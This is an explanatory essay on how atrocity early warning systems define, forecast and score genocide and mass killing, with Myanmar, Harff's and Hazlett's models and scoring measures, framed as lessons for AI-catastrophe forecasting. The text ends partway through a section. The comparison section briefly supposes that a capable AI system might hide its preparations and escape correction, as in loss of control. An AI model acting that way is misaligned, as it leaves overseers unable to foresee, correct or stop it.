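# What atrocity early warning systems teach about forecasting rare AI-enabled catastrophes

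## What atrocity early warning systems do

An atrocity early warning system estimates where genocide or mass killing may begin and warns people who could prevent it. Governments, universities, museums and charities have built such systems since the mid-1990s, after the outside world failed to stop the killings in Rwanda and Bosnia. Some consist of a statistical model and a yearly list of countries. Others rely on country experts, crowds of forecasters or residents who text when they see trouble coming.

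Forecasting is one step in atrocity early warning. Someone must first define the event, then someone must estimate its probability. If the estimate crosses a chosen threshold, a warning goes to people with the power to respond. They decide what to do, they or others act, and the forecasters later check the forecast against events. According to *Preventing Genocide*, the 2008 report of a panel that the United States Institute of Peace helped to convene, this process is often weakest between analysis and decision, because the analysis does not reach decision-makers or reaches them with no procedure for acting on it.

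### One warning from start to finish

The Myanmar case shows most of these steps. The Early Warning Project, which the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College run together, did the forecasting.

The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) defines a mass killing as the deliberate killing of at least 1,000 civilians within a year by armed groups in the same country, who target the victims as members of a particular group. In its early years the project forecast only killings by governments and their agents. It has always forecast the onset of a mass killing, meaning the start of a new episode, and not the continuation of an old one. In Myanmar, where by the project's count the state had been killing members of ethnic minorities in the east since 1948, it forecast the chance that the state would start a mass killing of another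 group.

The project estimated that chance by averaging three statistical models, described in the Early Warning Project's *Countries Most Likely to Experience State-Led Mass Killing* (2017). One used features of a country's politics that had preceded earlier genocides, such as authoritarian rule and an ideology that excludes part of the population. Another used forecasts of coups and civil wars, on the theory that threatened rulers resort to mass killing. The third used a machine-learning algorithm to find patterns in a large set of variables. An early assessment gave Myanmar a 14% chance of a new mass killing, the highest of 162 countries, followed by Sudan at 8.3%, as the news site Coconuts reported in *Myanmar most likely site of world's next mass killing*. Even Myanmar was therefore about six times more likely to avoid a new mass killing than to have one.

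The project treats the 30 highest-ranked countries as high-risk, so Myanmar was far above the threshold. When the project launched in 2015, it publicly ranked Myanmar first among the ten countries in the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's press release, *Early Warning Project Ranks Countries at Risk for Mass Atrocities*. In a report that year on the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in western Myanmar, the Museum's genocide prevention center argued that early warning signs of genocide were present. In April 2017 the project said that attacks on Rohingya communities in late 2016 could mark the start of a major escalation.

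This chain broke at decision and action. In 2024 the Museum's Naomi Kikoler wrote that warnings about Myanmar and similar cases had not prompted enough early action. The warning still succeeded as a forecast, because the Early Warning Project now dates a state-led mass killing of the Rohingya from 2016. A later episode in Myanmar shows how much a forecast's score depends on the length of the list of high-risk countries. The project ranked Myanmar 17th shortly before the army seized power in February 2021 and began killing suspected opponents on a scale that met its definition of mass killing. That forecast counts as a hit if the list has 30 countries, but would have been a miss if it had ten.

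### Slow and fast warnings

*Risk assessment and early warning systems*, an overview from the Inclusive Citizenship and Human Rights project, uses "risk assessment" for work such as yearly rankings of countries and "early warning" for monitoring situations that are already dangerous. Most writers also use "early warning system" for the whole process. Risk assessment draws on conditions that seldom change quickly, such as past atrocities, state-led discrimination and the type of regime. Short-term warning, over days or months, depends on events such as a contested election, a build-up of weapons, the removal of moderates from the leadership or emergency laws against a minority.

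The project's rankings can lag events by more than a year. Burundi stood 56th in the 2015 ranking and rose to sixth in the next one, after a failed coup, a return to more openly authoritarian rule and renewed civil conflict. Most of those changes had happened in the spring and summer of 2015, but the new ranking did not appear until April 2017. The delay occurs because most sources publish a year's figures some months after the year ends. The forecast for 2024 and 2025, which used data for 2023, appeared in mid-December 2024, when almost half of the period it covered was over.

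*Statistical Methods for Early Warning and Risk Assessment* (Zapata 2021) summarizes a seminar at which forecasters complained that annual data poorly suit the pace of policy. At a companion session, which Tahlia Mullen wrote up in the same set of reports, a participant recalled a faster kind of warning in Burundi. Analysts had written an assessment that named the developments to watch, and the assessment helped the US government send resources, including support for civil society groups, more quickly when violence broke out in 2015. This is one person's recollection and doesn't measure lives saved, but it describes a warning that changed what a government did.

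Nobody has found a reliable general set of signals for short-term warning. The Inclusive Citizenship overview finds no way to build a predictive model from the candidate signals, because there are so many and they vary so much from one conflict to the next. USIP's report makes a similar point about hate speech, which preceded the Holocaust and the Rwandan genocide but has also been widespread in many countries where no genocide followed. Before Kenya's December 2007 election, most analysts expected some violence, but none foresaw its scale or speed.

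A slow assessment helps analysts decide where to look closely and how to interpret ambiguous news. The same massacre or decree should worry them more in a country with many long-term risk factors than in one with few. *Taking Stock of Early Warning for Atrocity Prevention* (Zapata, Abdulshafi and colleagues, 2022) describes a very wide range of horizons, from ten-year statistical forecasts that researchers produce in distant capitals to text messages from people who are themselves in danger.

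### How the field developed

Statistical early warning began inside the US government. In 1994 Vice President Al Gore asked for a study of why states collapse, and the CIA set up the State Failure Task Force, a group of independent researchers. They compared states that had failed over the previous 40 years with states that had averted a crisis. "Failure" included civil wars and violent changes of regime as well as genocide. According to the Wilson Center's *ECSP Report 5*, three clusters of variables stood out: quality of life, openness to international trade and the level of democracy. King and Zeng's *Improving Forecasts of State Failure* (2001) was the first independent evaluation of the group's forecasts. The group later became the Political Instability Task Force.

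In 1998, after President Clinton launched an initiative on early warning, the CIA commissioned a study from the political scientist Barbara Harff that produced a model specifically for genocide. *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (Harff, 2003) examined 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, 35 of which were followed by genocide or "politicide", the mass murder of people for their political opposition. It identified six factors that, measured a year before the killing began, classified these past cases with 74% accuracy. The model covers only countries already in upheaval, so its scope is narrower than that of the Early Warning Project's model, which covers nearly every country in every year. Eight years later, *New Lessons Learned?* (Hazlett, 2011) found no other published paper devoted mainly to a statistical forecast of genocide.

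From 1999 the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates analysis across the US intelligence agencies, issued a classified Atrocities Watchlist every quarter. The Genocide Prevention Task Force, the panel behind *Preventing Genocide*, was concerned, among other things, that the watchlist achieved little. Former Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and former Secretary of Defense William Cohen chaired the panel, and its December 2008 report made 34 recommendations, according to USIP's *Genocide Prevention Task Force* page. The panel thought it was relatively easy to name the one or two dozen countries at highest risk but harder to get a response. It therefore proposed that a warning should automatically trigger a policy review, which would require officials to make a decision, even if they chose to do nothing.

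The Early Warning Project followed, with a test phase in 2013 and 2014 and a public launch in 2015. Albright presented it as an answer to the Task Force's call for earlier and clearer warning. The project has since added killings by rebels and other nonstate groups to its forecasts. The Global Fragility Act of 2019 includes the project's ranking among the lists that may guide the president's choice of priority countries. *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* (2025), the latest ranking, places Myanmar, Chad and Sudan at the top and India fourth. India's estimated risk is 7.5% by the end of 2026, the highest for any country without a mass killing already under way, according to The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities*.

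Several other organizations do related work:

- The UN Office on Genocide Prevention and the Responsibility to Protect warns from inside the United Nations, which appointed its first special adviser on genocide in 2004.
- Peoples under Threat, from Minority Rights Group International, identifies the countries whose peoples face the greatest risk.
- CrisisWatch, from the International Crisis Group, tracks conflicts around the world.
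- The Sentinel Project is a nonprofit that works on warning and prevention with communities at risk.
- The Atrocity Forecasting Project at ANU, the Australian National University, forecasts the onset of genocide and politicide.
- The European Union's Global Conflict Risk Index covers 140 countries over four years, and EU staff combine it with the judgment of country experts, as the Joint Research Centre's *The Global Conflict Risk Index and EU conflict Early Warning* explains.
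- VIEWS, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System, forecasts deaths in armed conflict; PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, publishes results from it.
- ConflictForecast estimates the risk of armed conflict up to a year ahead from newspaper text, a method that Conflict Forecast's *The Project* recommends for countries with no recent history of violence.

The last three forecast armed conflict in general, which is far more common than mass killing and therefore easier to study.

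### How to score a forecast

Mass killings happen in about 1.4% of countries per year, or roughly two countries. This share is their base rate. The Early Warning Project tested its model out of sample, building it on data from earlier years and trying it on later ones. About two in three of the countries that later had a new mass killing had ranked in the top 30 for risk. The following table applies those proportions to a hypothetical year in which mass killings begin in three of 168 countries.

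| | New mass killing | No new mass killing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (top 30) | 2 hits | 28 false alarms | 30 |
| Not flagged | 1 miss | 137 correctly left alone | 138 |
| Total | 3 | 165 | 168 |

Sensitivity is the share of events that the system flagged, here 2 of 3 (67%). Specificity is the share of non-events that it correctly left unflagged, here 137 of 165 (83%). Precision is the share of flagged cases in which the event then happened, here 2 of 30 (7%). A flagged country in this example is almost four times as likely as the average country to see a mass killing, but it still probably won't see one.

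Accuracy, the share of all countries classified correctly, is a poor guide when events are this rare. The list above classifies 139 of 168 countries correctly, or 83%. A forecaster who never flagged any country would get 165 right, or 98%, but would be useless because they would miss all three countries where an event occurred.

Sensitivity, specificity and precision all change with the threshold. The AUC ("area under the curve") doesn't, because it is calculated from the whole ranking. It is the chance that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen event above a randomly chosen non-event, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose the three countries in the example ranked 4th, 17th and 60th. Each can be paired with each of the 165 peaceful countries, which makes 495 pairs, and the country with the killing ranks higher in 420 of them. The AUC is 420/495, or 0.85. That looks impressive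 next to a precision of 7%, which is why participants in Zapata's seminar considered the AUC a poor measure for rare events. Some of them preferred to report the difference in average estimated risk between countries that suffered an event and the rest.

Unlike these measures, calibration tests whether the probabilities themselves are right. Among all the cases to which a forecaster gives a 10% chance, the event should happen in about one in ten. For rare events this check takes many years, because only four countries in the 2024–25 assessment had a risk above 10%. A rougher check is to compare the forecast total with the historical one. The average two-year risk in that assessment was 1.6%, which implies about 2.7 new mass killings across 168 countries, whereas the historical rate of 1.4% a year would imply about 4.7 over the same period. Either the world has become safer than its long-run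 average or the estimates are somewhat low, and a single two-year period is not enough to tell which.

The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell cases apart. For *N* forecasts, where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, it is the average squared error:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

A lower Brier score is better. A 14% forecast scores 0.74 if the event happens and 0.02 if it does not. When events are rare, forecasters' average scores tend to be close together. In the invented year, a forecaster who gives every country a probability of zero scores 0.0179, and one who gives every country the true base rate scores 0.0175. A low Brier score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score from forecasting the base rate for every country.

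If a warning leads governments to prevent a killing, the warning appears in the table as a false alarm, and no formula solves this problem. Participants in the same seminar asked whether forecasting methods could detect such successes at all.

### Why compare atrocities with AI catastrophes

Three possible catastrophes involving AI pose a similar forecasting problem. AI-enabled political violence is large-scale killing or injury for political ends that governments or armed groups plan, direct or carry out using AI. AI-enabled mass surveillance is the use of AI to identify and follow most of a population closely enough to suppress opposition. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their overseers' intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop them.

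Like mass killings, AI-enabled catastrophes would be rare, so even a good forecaster would raise many false alarms. The people or AI systems causing them could also react to being forecast. A government planning a massacre may hide its preparations, and a capable AI system might do the same. Officials would have to accept definite losses now, in money, strained relations or delayed technology, to prevent a harm that might never have come.

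The main limit of the comparison is that loss of control has no past case on a catastrophic scale, so nobody can calculate its base rate or count forecasters' hits and misses. By contrast, Harff compared 35 upheavals that led to genocide or politicide with 91 that did not, and the Early Warning Project fits its model to records of mass killing since 1960. Political violence and mass surveillance at least have long histories without AI.

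## Defining the event and recording when it happens

Forecasters need a list of past events to build or test a model, and what goes on it depends on how they define the event. Two definitions matter most here: Harff's definition of genocide and politicide, which the Political Instability Task Force and the Atrocity Forecasting Project adopted, and the Early Warning Project's definition of mass killing. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *What Constitutes a Mass Killing?* acknowledges that there is no single right definition. But a forecaster who doesn't settle on one can't build a sound model or check whether its forecasts came true.

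### Genocide, politicide and mass killing

Harff started from the UN Genocide Convention, which covers acts meant to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. The Convention omits political groups because the Soviet Union and its allies rejected a draft that included them. Harff added political groups, dropped the Convention's reference to mental harm and allowed for rebel perpetrators in civil wars. Harff's definition of a genocide or politicide is a sustained policy, by a government, its agents or one side in a civil war, intended to destroy a communal or political group in whole or in part. Which term applies depends on how the killers see their victims. Harff classes Iraq's 1987 Anfal campaign against the Kurds, which many people call a genocide, as a politicide because its main targets were rural supporters of two Kurdish parties.

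This definition sets no minimum number of deaths. Harff counts the killing of about 900 Baha'is in Iran under Khomeini as genocide. Duration matters more. The list leaves out isolated massacres, such as the one in Beirut's Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in 1982, and its shortest episode, Rwanda's, lasted about 100 days. The Political Instability Task Force's *Problem Set Codebook* adapts Harff's rules and sets a minimum of six months, which would exclude Rwanda if applied strictly. The codebook describes the six-month figure as partly arbitrary.

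The Early Warning Project's definition of mass killing relies on a death count and doesn't require an intent to destroy the targeted group, which need not be ethnic or political. The project's *Mass Killing Onsets and Endings through 2023* (2024) therefore includes the Philippine campaign against people accused of using or selling drugs. Starvation and forced relocation count if the perpetrators know these will cause widespread death, but accidental civilian deaths in war generally don't count.

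The threshold of 1,000 deaths in a year excludes some severe repression. In Venezuela, a UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the government had committed crimes against humanity, but the Early Warning Project has seen no large-scale killing there. The project also leaves out Haiti, where gangs killed at least 115 people in an attack in October 2024, because the gangs and security forces operate independently and the project does not think they systematically target a specific group.

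The Early Warning Project chose to forecast mass killing rather than genocide partly for practical reasons. Its *Why We Assess Risks of Mass Killing Rather Than Genocide* explains that a model trained on very few past cases will struggle to find a pattern. New genocides and politicides occur in about 0.5% of countries per year, compared with 1.4% for mass killings. A much broader definition would supply more cases but would be less useful to officials. Meisel (2025), in *From Myanmar to Gaza, Ukraine to Sudan*, reports that 111 countries experienced some form of mass atrocity in 2024, according to a University of Denver index, and a list that long would hardly help an official decide where to look first.

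The Early Warning Project also excludes most killing across borders. Its record omits Russian forces' deliberate killing of civilians in Ukraine, the Saudi-led coalition's killing of civilians in Yemen, and civilian deaths in the war between Israel and Hamas. The only exception is a foreign force that closely coordinates its killing with the victims' own government. The project calls the exclusion a pragmatic judgment about what it can forecast reliably, not a moral one. A low ranking therefore does not mean that a country faces a low risk of mass killing by an invader. Harff's definition has no such exclusion, and the list of cases includes Indonesia's killings from December 1975, the month it invaded East Timor.

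### Counting a second episode

In a country that already has a mass killing, such as Myanmar, the Early Warning Project records a new onset when the killers start targeting another group or a different perpetrator starts killing. In Sudan, it recorded a second mass killing in Darfur in 2023, by a militia called the Rapid Support Forces. It regards the same militia as the main perpetrator of the first, which began in 2003 and also targeted non-Arab civilians in Darfur. It counted the second as a new onset because the militia had gone to war with the army that had supported it, so its killings no longer counted as the state's.

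Harff took nearly the opposite approach with Uganda. Idi Amin's government killed people there until 1979, and Milton Obote's government began killing members of other groups in late 1980. Harff regards these as distinct genocides but treated them as one case in the statistical analysis because less than two years separated them. Under the Darfur rule, they would have been two onsets. Fitting a model to a record with two onsets, rather than one long event, would make it estimate a higher risk of mass killing where one had recently occurred.

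### How far the records disagree

Coders who apply similar definitions still disagree about what happened. In *Genocide Forecasting*, Goldsmith and Butcher needed to know which countries had suffered genocide or politicide between 2011 and 2015 so they could score the Atrocity Forecasting Project's predictions. The Task Force had coded two onsets. Genocide Watch, a nongovernmental organization that sorts countries into stages, had moved nine countries to its "extermination" stage. The UN's special advisers on genocide prevention and the responsibility to protect had issued warnings about 13 countries.

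The following table shows six of the countries involved. The last column gives the starting years of the mass killings that the Early Warning Project considered ongoing at the end of 2023.

| Country | Task Force onset | Genocide Watch onset | UN warnings | Early Warning Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 2014 | 2014 | 2014 | 2003 |
| Central African Republic | 2013 | None | 2013, 2014 | 2013 |
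| Syria | None | 2011 | Every year, 2011–15 | 2011, 2012 |
| South Sudan | None | 2014 | 2013, 2014 | 2013 (two) |
| Nigeria | None | 2014 | None | 2009, 2010 |
| Myanmar | None | None | 2013, 2015 | 1948, 2016, 2021 |

The first three records agree only on Iraq in 2014, but the Early Warning Project dates the start of that killing, by Islamic State and associated militias, to 2003. Some of the disagreement is unsurprising because a UN warning concerns a risk and may come before any killing. However, the Task Force and Genocide Watch both try to identify genocide, and they differ over Syria.

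Older cases are also disputed. Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues (2020), in *Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset*, recoded the period since 1946 and compared their onsets with the Task Force's. They matched 24 of the Task Force's onsets and could not match 18, mostly because of disagreements about dates. For Sri Lanka, the Task Force dates the onset to September 2008, when the government launched its final offensive against the Tamil Tigers. Butcher and colleagues date it to January 2009, when they judge that the army began deliberately targeting Tamil civilians. A forecast of an onset in 2009 would therefore be correct under the second date but a false alarm under the first.

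At least five of the 18 were disputes about whether the event belonged on the list. Harff attributes about 500,000 deaths to politicide in Angola's civil war. Butcher and colleagues exclude the war because they think disease and starvation caused most of the deaths, and because retreating forces were as likely to kill their own supporters as the other side's. The Task Force codes the whole of Sudan's 1956 to 1972 war as genocide, but Butcher and colleagues found evidence of only two qualifying massacres, both in 1965. They publish a "data diary" explaining each decision, so a critic can see where the two readings differ, while the Task Force offers no comparable documentation.

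### Late, missing and biased data

The Task Force is also slow to update its record. Until mid-2017, the record covered genocides and politicides only up to 2014, which is one reason Goldsmith and Butcher looked for alternatives. Confusingly, the Task Force describes the list as no longer updated as of 2010, yet the record includes the 2013 and 2014 onsets in the table above. The version that the Center for Systemic Peace distributes ends in 2018.

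The Early Warning Project updates its record every year, but it may not recognize an onset until years later. Militant Islamist groups in Burkina Faso killed more than 1,200 civilians in 2023, which met the definition. In August 2024, the project published its decision to backdate the onset to 2019, the first year with more than 100 deaths, as its rules require. Anyone who now scores the forecasts for 2019 must count an onset that nobody could have recorded at the time.

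These decisions also affect future forecasts. Six of the inputs that the Early Warning Project lists for its model, including whether a country has had a mass killing since 1945, come from the project's own record. Burkina Faso rose from 29th to sixth in the next ranking, mainly because of the newly coded onset and a ban on some political parties.

The other inputs lag too, so the 2024–25 forecast did not reflect Bangladesh's violent crackdown on protesters in 2024 or the fall of Bashar al-Assad in Syria. The Early Warning Project has an online tool that lets users make such corrections themselves. Bangladesh ranked 13th, with a risk of 4.9%. If a user enters systematic political killings that top leaders approve or incite, its risk rises to 8% and it moves to sixth. The lag has persisted. The project's *Summary Handout* (2025) for the 2025–26 assessment did not come out until December 15,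 2025.

Data from some places may never become available. The project warns that its figures may not reflect conditions in China's Xinjiang region, North Korea and other areas where governments restrict access or information is scarce. Its coding rule makes the problem worse, because it presumes that nothing has changed when the evidence is inconclusive. The list will therefore tend to keep a mass killing that began before a country closed itself off, such as the one the project dates from 1948 in North Korea, and to miss a new one in an equally closed place.

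Even in a country that many organizations watch, death counts can be very inaccurate. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website, asked its users about new mass killings in 2017 and 2018. When it settled the question for South Sudan, one conflict database listed 497 civilian deaths over the 12 months, well below the threshold of 1,000. A later study counted 23,922 deaths, according to Good Judgment Open's *Early Warning Project Question Resolutions*. That figure includes deaths other than those of civilians targeted by armed groups, but if even one in 20 qualified, the total would pass the threshold.

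Hindsight creates a different error. A scholar who knows that a government organized a genocide in 1994 may rate its ideology in 1993 as more extreme than an observer would have at the time. A model trained on such ratings will look accurate on past cases but do worse on future ones, whose outcomes the raters can't know. The Early Warning Project tries to use only variables with little risk of this bias, so it has to leave out some promising ones, such as dangerous speech, for which no data meet its standards.

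### Changing what is forecast

Much of this trouble arises because genocide is rare and sharply defined, so several researchers have proposed forecasting something else. Ulfelder (2011), in *Making a Case for (Imperfect) Statistical Modeling*, recommended aiming "wider" and "lower". Wider meant forecasting all mass killing, not only genocide, which also avoids political arguments over the word "genocide". Lower meant forecasting the first significant atrocities, for instance more than 25 civilian deaths in a quarter or 100 in a year, in places where such killing was not already happening. Both changes give a model more cases to learn from, and the second could leave more time to act.

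A broader definition can combine distinct periods of violence into one event. One dataset of state-led mass killing treats Iran from 1979 to 2010 as a single episode, so a model trained on it can't learn when the deadliest periods within those years began. A lower death threshold has a different drawback, because most small campaigns stay small. Using a threshold of 25 deaths a year, Butcher and colleagues found 201 episodes between 1946 and 2017, of which 85 met their test for genocide or politicide. Officials warned of the smaller event would still not know which cases will escalate, and Ulfelder says from experience that changes in the scale of violence are extremely hard to predict.

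A lower threshold also has the advantage of capturing attempts that somebody stopped. The Task Force's record leaves out East Timor in 1999 and Libya in 2011, where outside intervention may have prevented a genocide. Both count as non-events in that record, so a model trained on it may underestimate the danger in similar countries.

Goldsmith and Butcher proposed replacing the yes-or-no label with a severity scale, so that readers could see where a coder had drawn the line. The dataset they later built with colleagues has an eight-point scale based on total deaths and two kinds of evidence of intent: public statements and organized preparation. Users can choose their own cutoff. But combining deaths and intent in one scale can give odd results. A militant group in India that killed 36 people in 1996 scores one point higher than the rebels who killed about 70,000 in Zaire starting that year,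 because the coders found both kinds of evidence for the first group and only one for the second. Butcher and colleagues may also have missed threats in local languages, because they relied on English-language sources for public statements. The Political Instability Task Force had earlier tried several severity scales for genocide but couldn't code them reliably. It used annual deaths instead, and in a few cases it spread an estimated total evenly over the years.

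Håvard Hegre, who leads the VIEWS forecasting system, would drop the threshold altogether. In an essay in the collection by Zapata and colleagues, Hegre argues for forecasting the number of deaths in each of a series of short periods, such as each of the next 36 months, whether or not violence is already under way. This is partly because thresholds are arbitrary. In 2020, a cutoff of 1,000 deaths would have just included the fighting in Ethiopia's Tigray region but excluded Mali and Burkina Faso. A cutoff of 500 would have included those two but still excluded Cameroon, and a cutoff of 25 would have included Algeria, which was relatively quiet. A yes-or-no model that uses the highest cutoff puts Mali and Namibia in the same category, so it can't learn from the difference between them.

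Forecasts of numbers are also easier to grade. If 1,000 people die in a month, a forecast of 900 was much better than a forecast of 200, but both count as misses if the question was whether deaths would reach 1,000. Monthly forecasts can take in new data quickly, and a forecaster can attach probabilities to several levels, such as a 50% chance of more than 500 deaths and a 5% chance of more than 1,000. Hegre sees hardly any disadvantage for users, because they can convert the numbers back into any yes-or-no forecast they prefer. For modelers, however, the systems are considerably harder to build and maintain.

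That understates the drawback for anyone concerned with genocide. A forecast of total deaths can't be converted into a forecast of genocide or of a new mass killing, because it doesn't specify who will do the killing, which group they will target or why. Including ongoing violence also draws attention to wars that officials already know about, whereas the Early Warning Project forecasts only new episodes because it thinks the opportunities for prevention are greatest before large-scale killing begins. A model that predicts numbers also needs reliable numbers to learn from. Harff describes some of the death tolls in the record as little more than guesses, and the two figures for South Sudan differ by a factor of almost 50. VIEWS has since begun to forecast numbers of deaths, and PRIO notes that these forecasts tend to be too low.

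## Statistical models and how accurate they have been

Most statistical models of atrocity are built by comparing past cases in which killing began with past cases in which it did not. A researcher measures the same features of every country before the outcome and has a computer find the weights that best separate the two groups. Applying those weights to current data gives an estimated risk for each country.

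Knowing how far to trust the estimates is much harder. A model can be very good at sorting the cases its builders used and still fail on new ones, so an out-of-sample test is better evidence than a good fit. A forecast published before the events is better still, because the forecaster could not have adjusted it to fit the outcome. Genocide researchers have many good fits and back-tests but very few published forecasts old enough to score.

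### Harff's six risk factors

Harff modeled only countries already in an internal war or regime collapse. This made sense because only one genocide or politicide in Harff's record, in Syria in 1981, did not happen during or just after such an upheaval. It also kept the model from learning obvious differences, such as that Rwanda was in more danger than France.

The method was logistic regression, which is still the basis of most models in this field. It works with odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. If *p* is the probability of genocide and each *x* is a risk factor, the model is:

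log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Fitting the model means finding the *b* values that make the observed outcomes most likely. Because the equation adds logarithms, each risk factor multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, whatever the other factors are. The following table shows the multipliers for the six factors in Harff's final model. A p-value is the chance of seeing an association at least as strong as the one observed if the factor had no real connection to genocide, so a lower p-value is stronger evidence of a connection. The last column gives the p-values from Hazlett's corrected version of the model, which appears below.

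| Risk factor | Multiplies the odds by | p-value (Harff) | p-value (Hazlett) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe upheaval over the previous 15 years | 1.70 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| An earlier genocide or politicide | 3.39 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| A ruling elite with an exclusionary ideology | 2.55 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Autocracy | 3.40 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| A ruling elite drawn from an ethnic minority | 2.56 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Low openness to trade | 2.58 | Under 0.01 | 0.001 |

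An exclusionary ideology is a belief system that justifies restricting, persecuting or eliminating certain categories of people. Harff's examples include strict Marxism-Leninism, doctrines of ethnic superiority and the rigid anticommunism of some Latin American military governments.

The probability of genocide rises quickly as risk factors accumulate, because each one multiplies the odds. A country in upheaval has a 2.8% chance of genocide if it has none of the six factors, 9% if its only factor is an autocratic government, and 90% if it has all six, which together multiply the odds by about 330. In Harff's data for 2001, only Iraq had all six. The estimates are imprecise, however. For a country with severe upheaval, a minority elite, low trade openness and an autocratic government, the model gives 52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 77%.

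Harff also found that ethnic diversity made no difference to whether an upheaval led to genocide. Neither did infant mortality, which she used as a measure of poverty, although poor countries are more likely to fall into upheaval in the first place.

Harff flagged every upheaval with an estimated probability of genocide or politicide of at least 25%. This rule caught 26 of the 35 upheavals that led to either and correctly left 66 of the other 91 unflagged, so it sorted 92 of the 126 cases correctly, or 73%. Never predicting genocide would have scored 72% while missing every genocide, so the AUC of 0.83 is a fairer measure of the model. But Harff chose the variables, weights and threshold using the same 126 cases, and moving the threshold from 26% to 25% caught one more genocide.

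Harff attributed five of the nine missed genocides to problems of timing. In Sudan, Afghanistan and El Salvador, the mass killing may have started well after the recorded date. For Chile in 1973 and the Philippines in 1972, the model used data from the year before, when both countries were still democracies. Augusto Pinochet then overthrew Chile's elected government, Ferdinand Marcos declared martial law in the Philippines, and both regimes began killing their opponents. Counting all five cases as successes would raise the model's sensitivity from 74% to 89%. That is too generous for Chile and the Philippines, because running the model a year ahead would have produced no warning for either country. A yearly model of slow-moving conditions will miss a sudden seizure of power.

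Harff also applied the model to 25 countries with armed conflicts in 2001. Myanmar had five of the six factors, and Harff named its possible victims: the democratic opposition, several ethnic minorities and the Muslims of Arakan, now Rakhine state. The Early Warning Project counts two mass killings by the state since then, one of the Rohingya that began in 2016 and one of suspected opponents of the army that began in 2021. Harff's list was perceptive but had no end date, so officials could not tell from it whether to expect killing in one year or in 15. Harff thought at the time that foreign investment and negotiations with rebel groups were reducing the danger.

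### What the probabilities meant

Eight years later, Hazlett pointed out that it was unclear exactly what Harff's model was estimating. A forecaster might want to know whether an upheaval will ever lead to genocide, or whether genocide will begin in the next year. In Iraq, for example, the record dates an upheaval from 1980 and a politicide from 1988, so for most of the 1980s a forecast that mass murder would start within a year would have been wrong, even though it did eventually start.

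Harff's data mixed the two questions. For upheavals that led to genocide, the measurements came from the year before the killing. For the rest, they came from between one year before the upheaval began and three years after. A forecaster cannot follow that rule, because it requires knowing in advance which upheavals will end in genocide. The rule also made the task too easy, because no comparison case came from an upheaval that later led to genocide. The model was therefore never tested on distinguishing the year before a genocide from an earlier year in the same country.

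Reading the results as next-year probabilities would also have exaggerated the risk about eightfold. In Harff's data, 35 of 126 cases (28%) were genocides. The same period contained more than 1,000 country-years of upheaval, and a genocide began after fewer than 3.5% of them. The usual correction, which King and Zeng had described, scales the odds down to match the true base rate, and would turn an estimate of 50% into about 9%. Hazlett warned that even the corrected figures would not be valid next-year probabilities, because Harff had not drawn the comparison years at random.

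Hazlett therefore re-estimated the model to answer only the question of whether an upheaval would ever lead to genocide, taking all measurements from the year before the upheaval began. As the table shows, an earlier genocide and a minority elite then lost their predictive value. The model worked just as well without them. At the 25% threshold, the remaining four factors caught 27 of 33 genocides, or 82%. (The total is lower than 35 because Hazlett counted each upheaval once, even if it contained two genocides.)

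One reason for the seemingly odd result that an earlier genocide does not matter is that the record starts in 1955. A country with no earlier genocide in the record may have come through an upheaval without one, or it may have had no earlier upheaval in that period. The result also mattered outside the field. The Genocide Prevention Task Force had cited Harff's risk factors, and Minority Rights Group International had used them in its watchlist, so analysts were looking for two warning signs with little statistical support.

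Hazlett then built an alternative model on the theory that governments use genocide as a strategy against serious challengers. It kept ideology and trade openness and added whether the upheaval began with a war, how much iron and steel the country produced (a rough measure of state strength), and the combined effect of army size and limits on the ruler's power. On the cases used to build it, this model identified 91% of genocides, nine percentage points more than the corrected version of Harff's. Hazlett then repeatedly held back 18 upheavals at random, built both models on the others and tested them on the 18. In these tests, the new model identified 76% of genocides, and its lead shrank to three points. Most of its apparent advantage had come from fitting chance patterns in the past cases, which statisticians call overfitting.

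The eighteen upheavals that had begun since Harff's data ended provided a weaker test. None had led to genocide, so they could not show whether either model would have caught one. The corrected Harff model implied 1.4 genocides among them and Hazlett's implied 1.1, both roughly consistent with what happened. The genocide in Darfur took place in this period but was excluded from the test because the Task Force treated Sudan as having been in one continuous upheaval since 1983, which had already produced a genocide. Hazlett found that both models would have flagged Darfur if Sudan's old upheaval had counted as over, so the definition of a case may have excluded the models' best success.

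Hazlett also tried to forecast genocide in the next year, and the results were much weaker. With a threshold of 10%, the model caught 56% of onsets, and 14 of its 67 warnings were right. Some of the wrong warnings were only early, including eight for Iraq, which the model flagged year after year before the killing began. The risk factors also differed. Upheavals that began with a war were more likely to lead to genocide eventually, but a year of war was less likely than other years of upheaval to be followed by the start of a genocide the next year. Hazlett attributes this to the length of wars, which spreads even a high total risk thinly over many years. These models are therefore better at estimating whether a country is in danger than when the killing will start.

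### Two published lists from the Atrocity Forecasting Project

The Atrocity Forecasting Project forecasts five years ahead for almost every country, not only those in upheaval. It uses a generalized additive model, a relative of logistic regression in which a factor's effect can follow a curve estimated from the data. For instance, risk might rise with population up to a certain size and then level off. Some inputs change slowly, such as infant mortality, ethnic divisions and state-led discrimination, while others change faster, including guerrilla warfare, conflict in neighboring countries and elections due in the next few years. Elections are a convenient input because forecasters usually know their dates in advance.

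Goldsmith and Butcher tested the project's list of 15 countries for 2011–15 against onsets recorded by the Task Force, onsets recorded by Genocide Watch, and warnings from the UN advisers. Their score for UN warnings omits Burundi, which was on the project's list and received a warning in 2015. Including Burundi changes the score from 4 of 12 warned countries flagged to 5 of 13, so the following table uses results recounted from their list of events.

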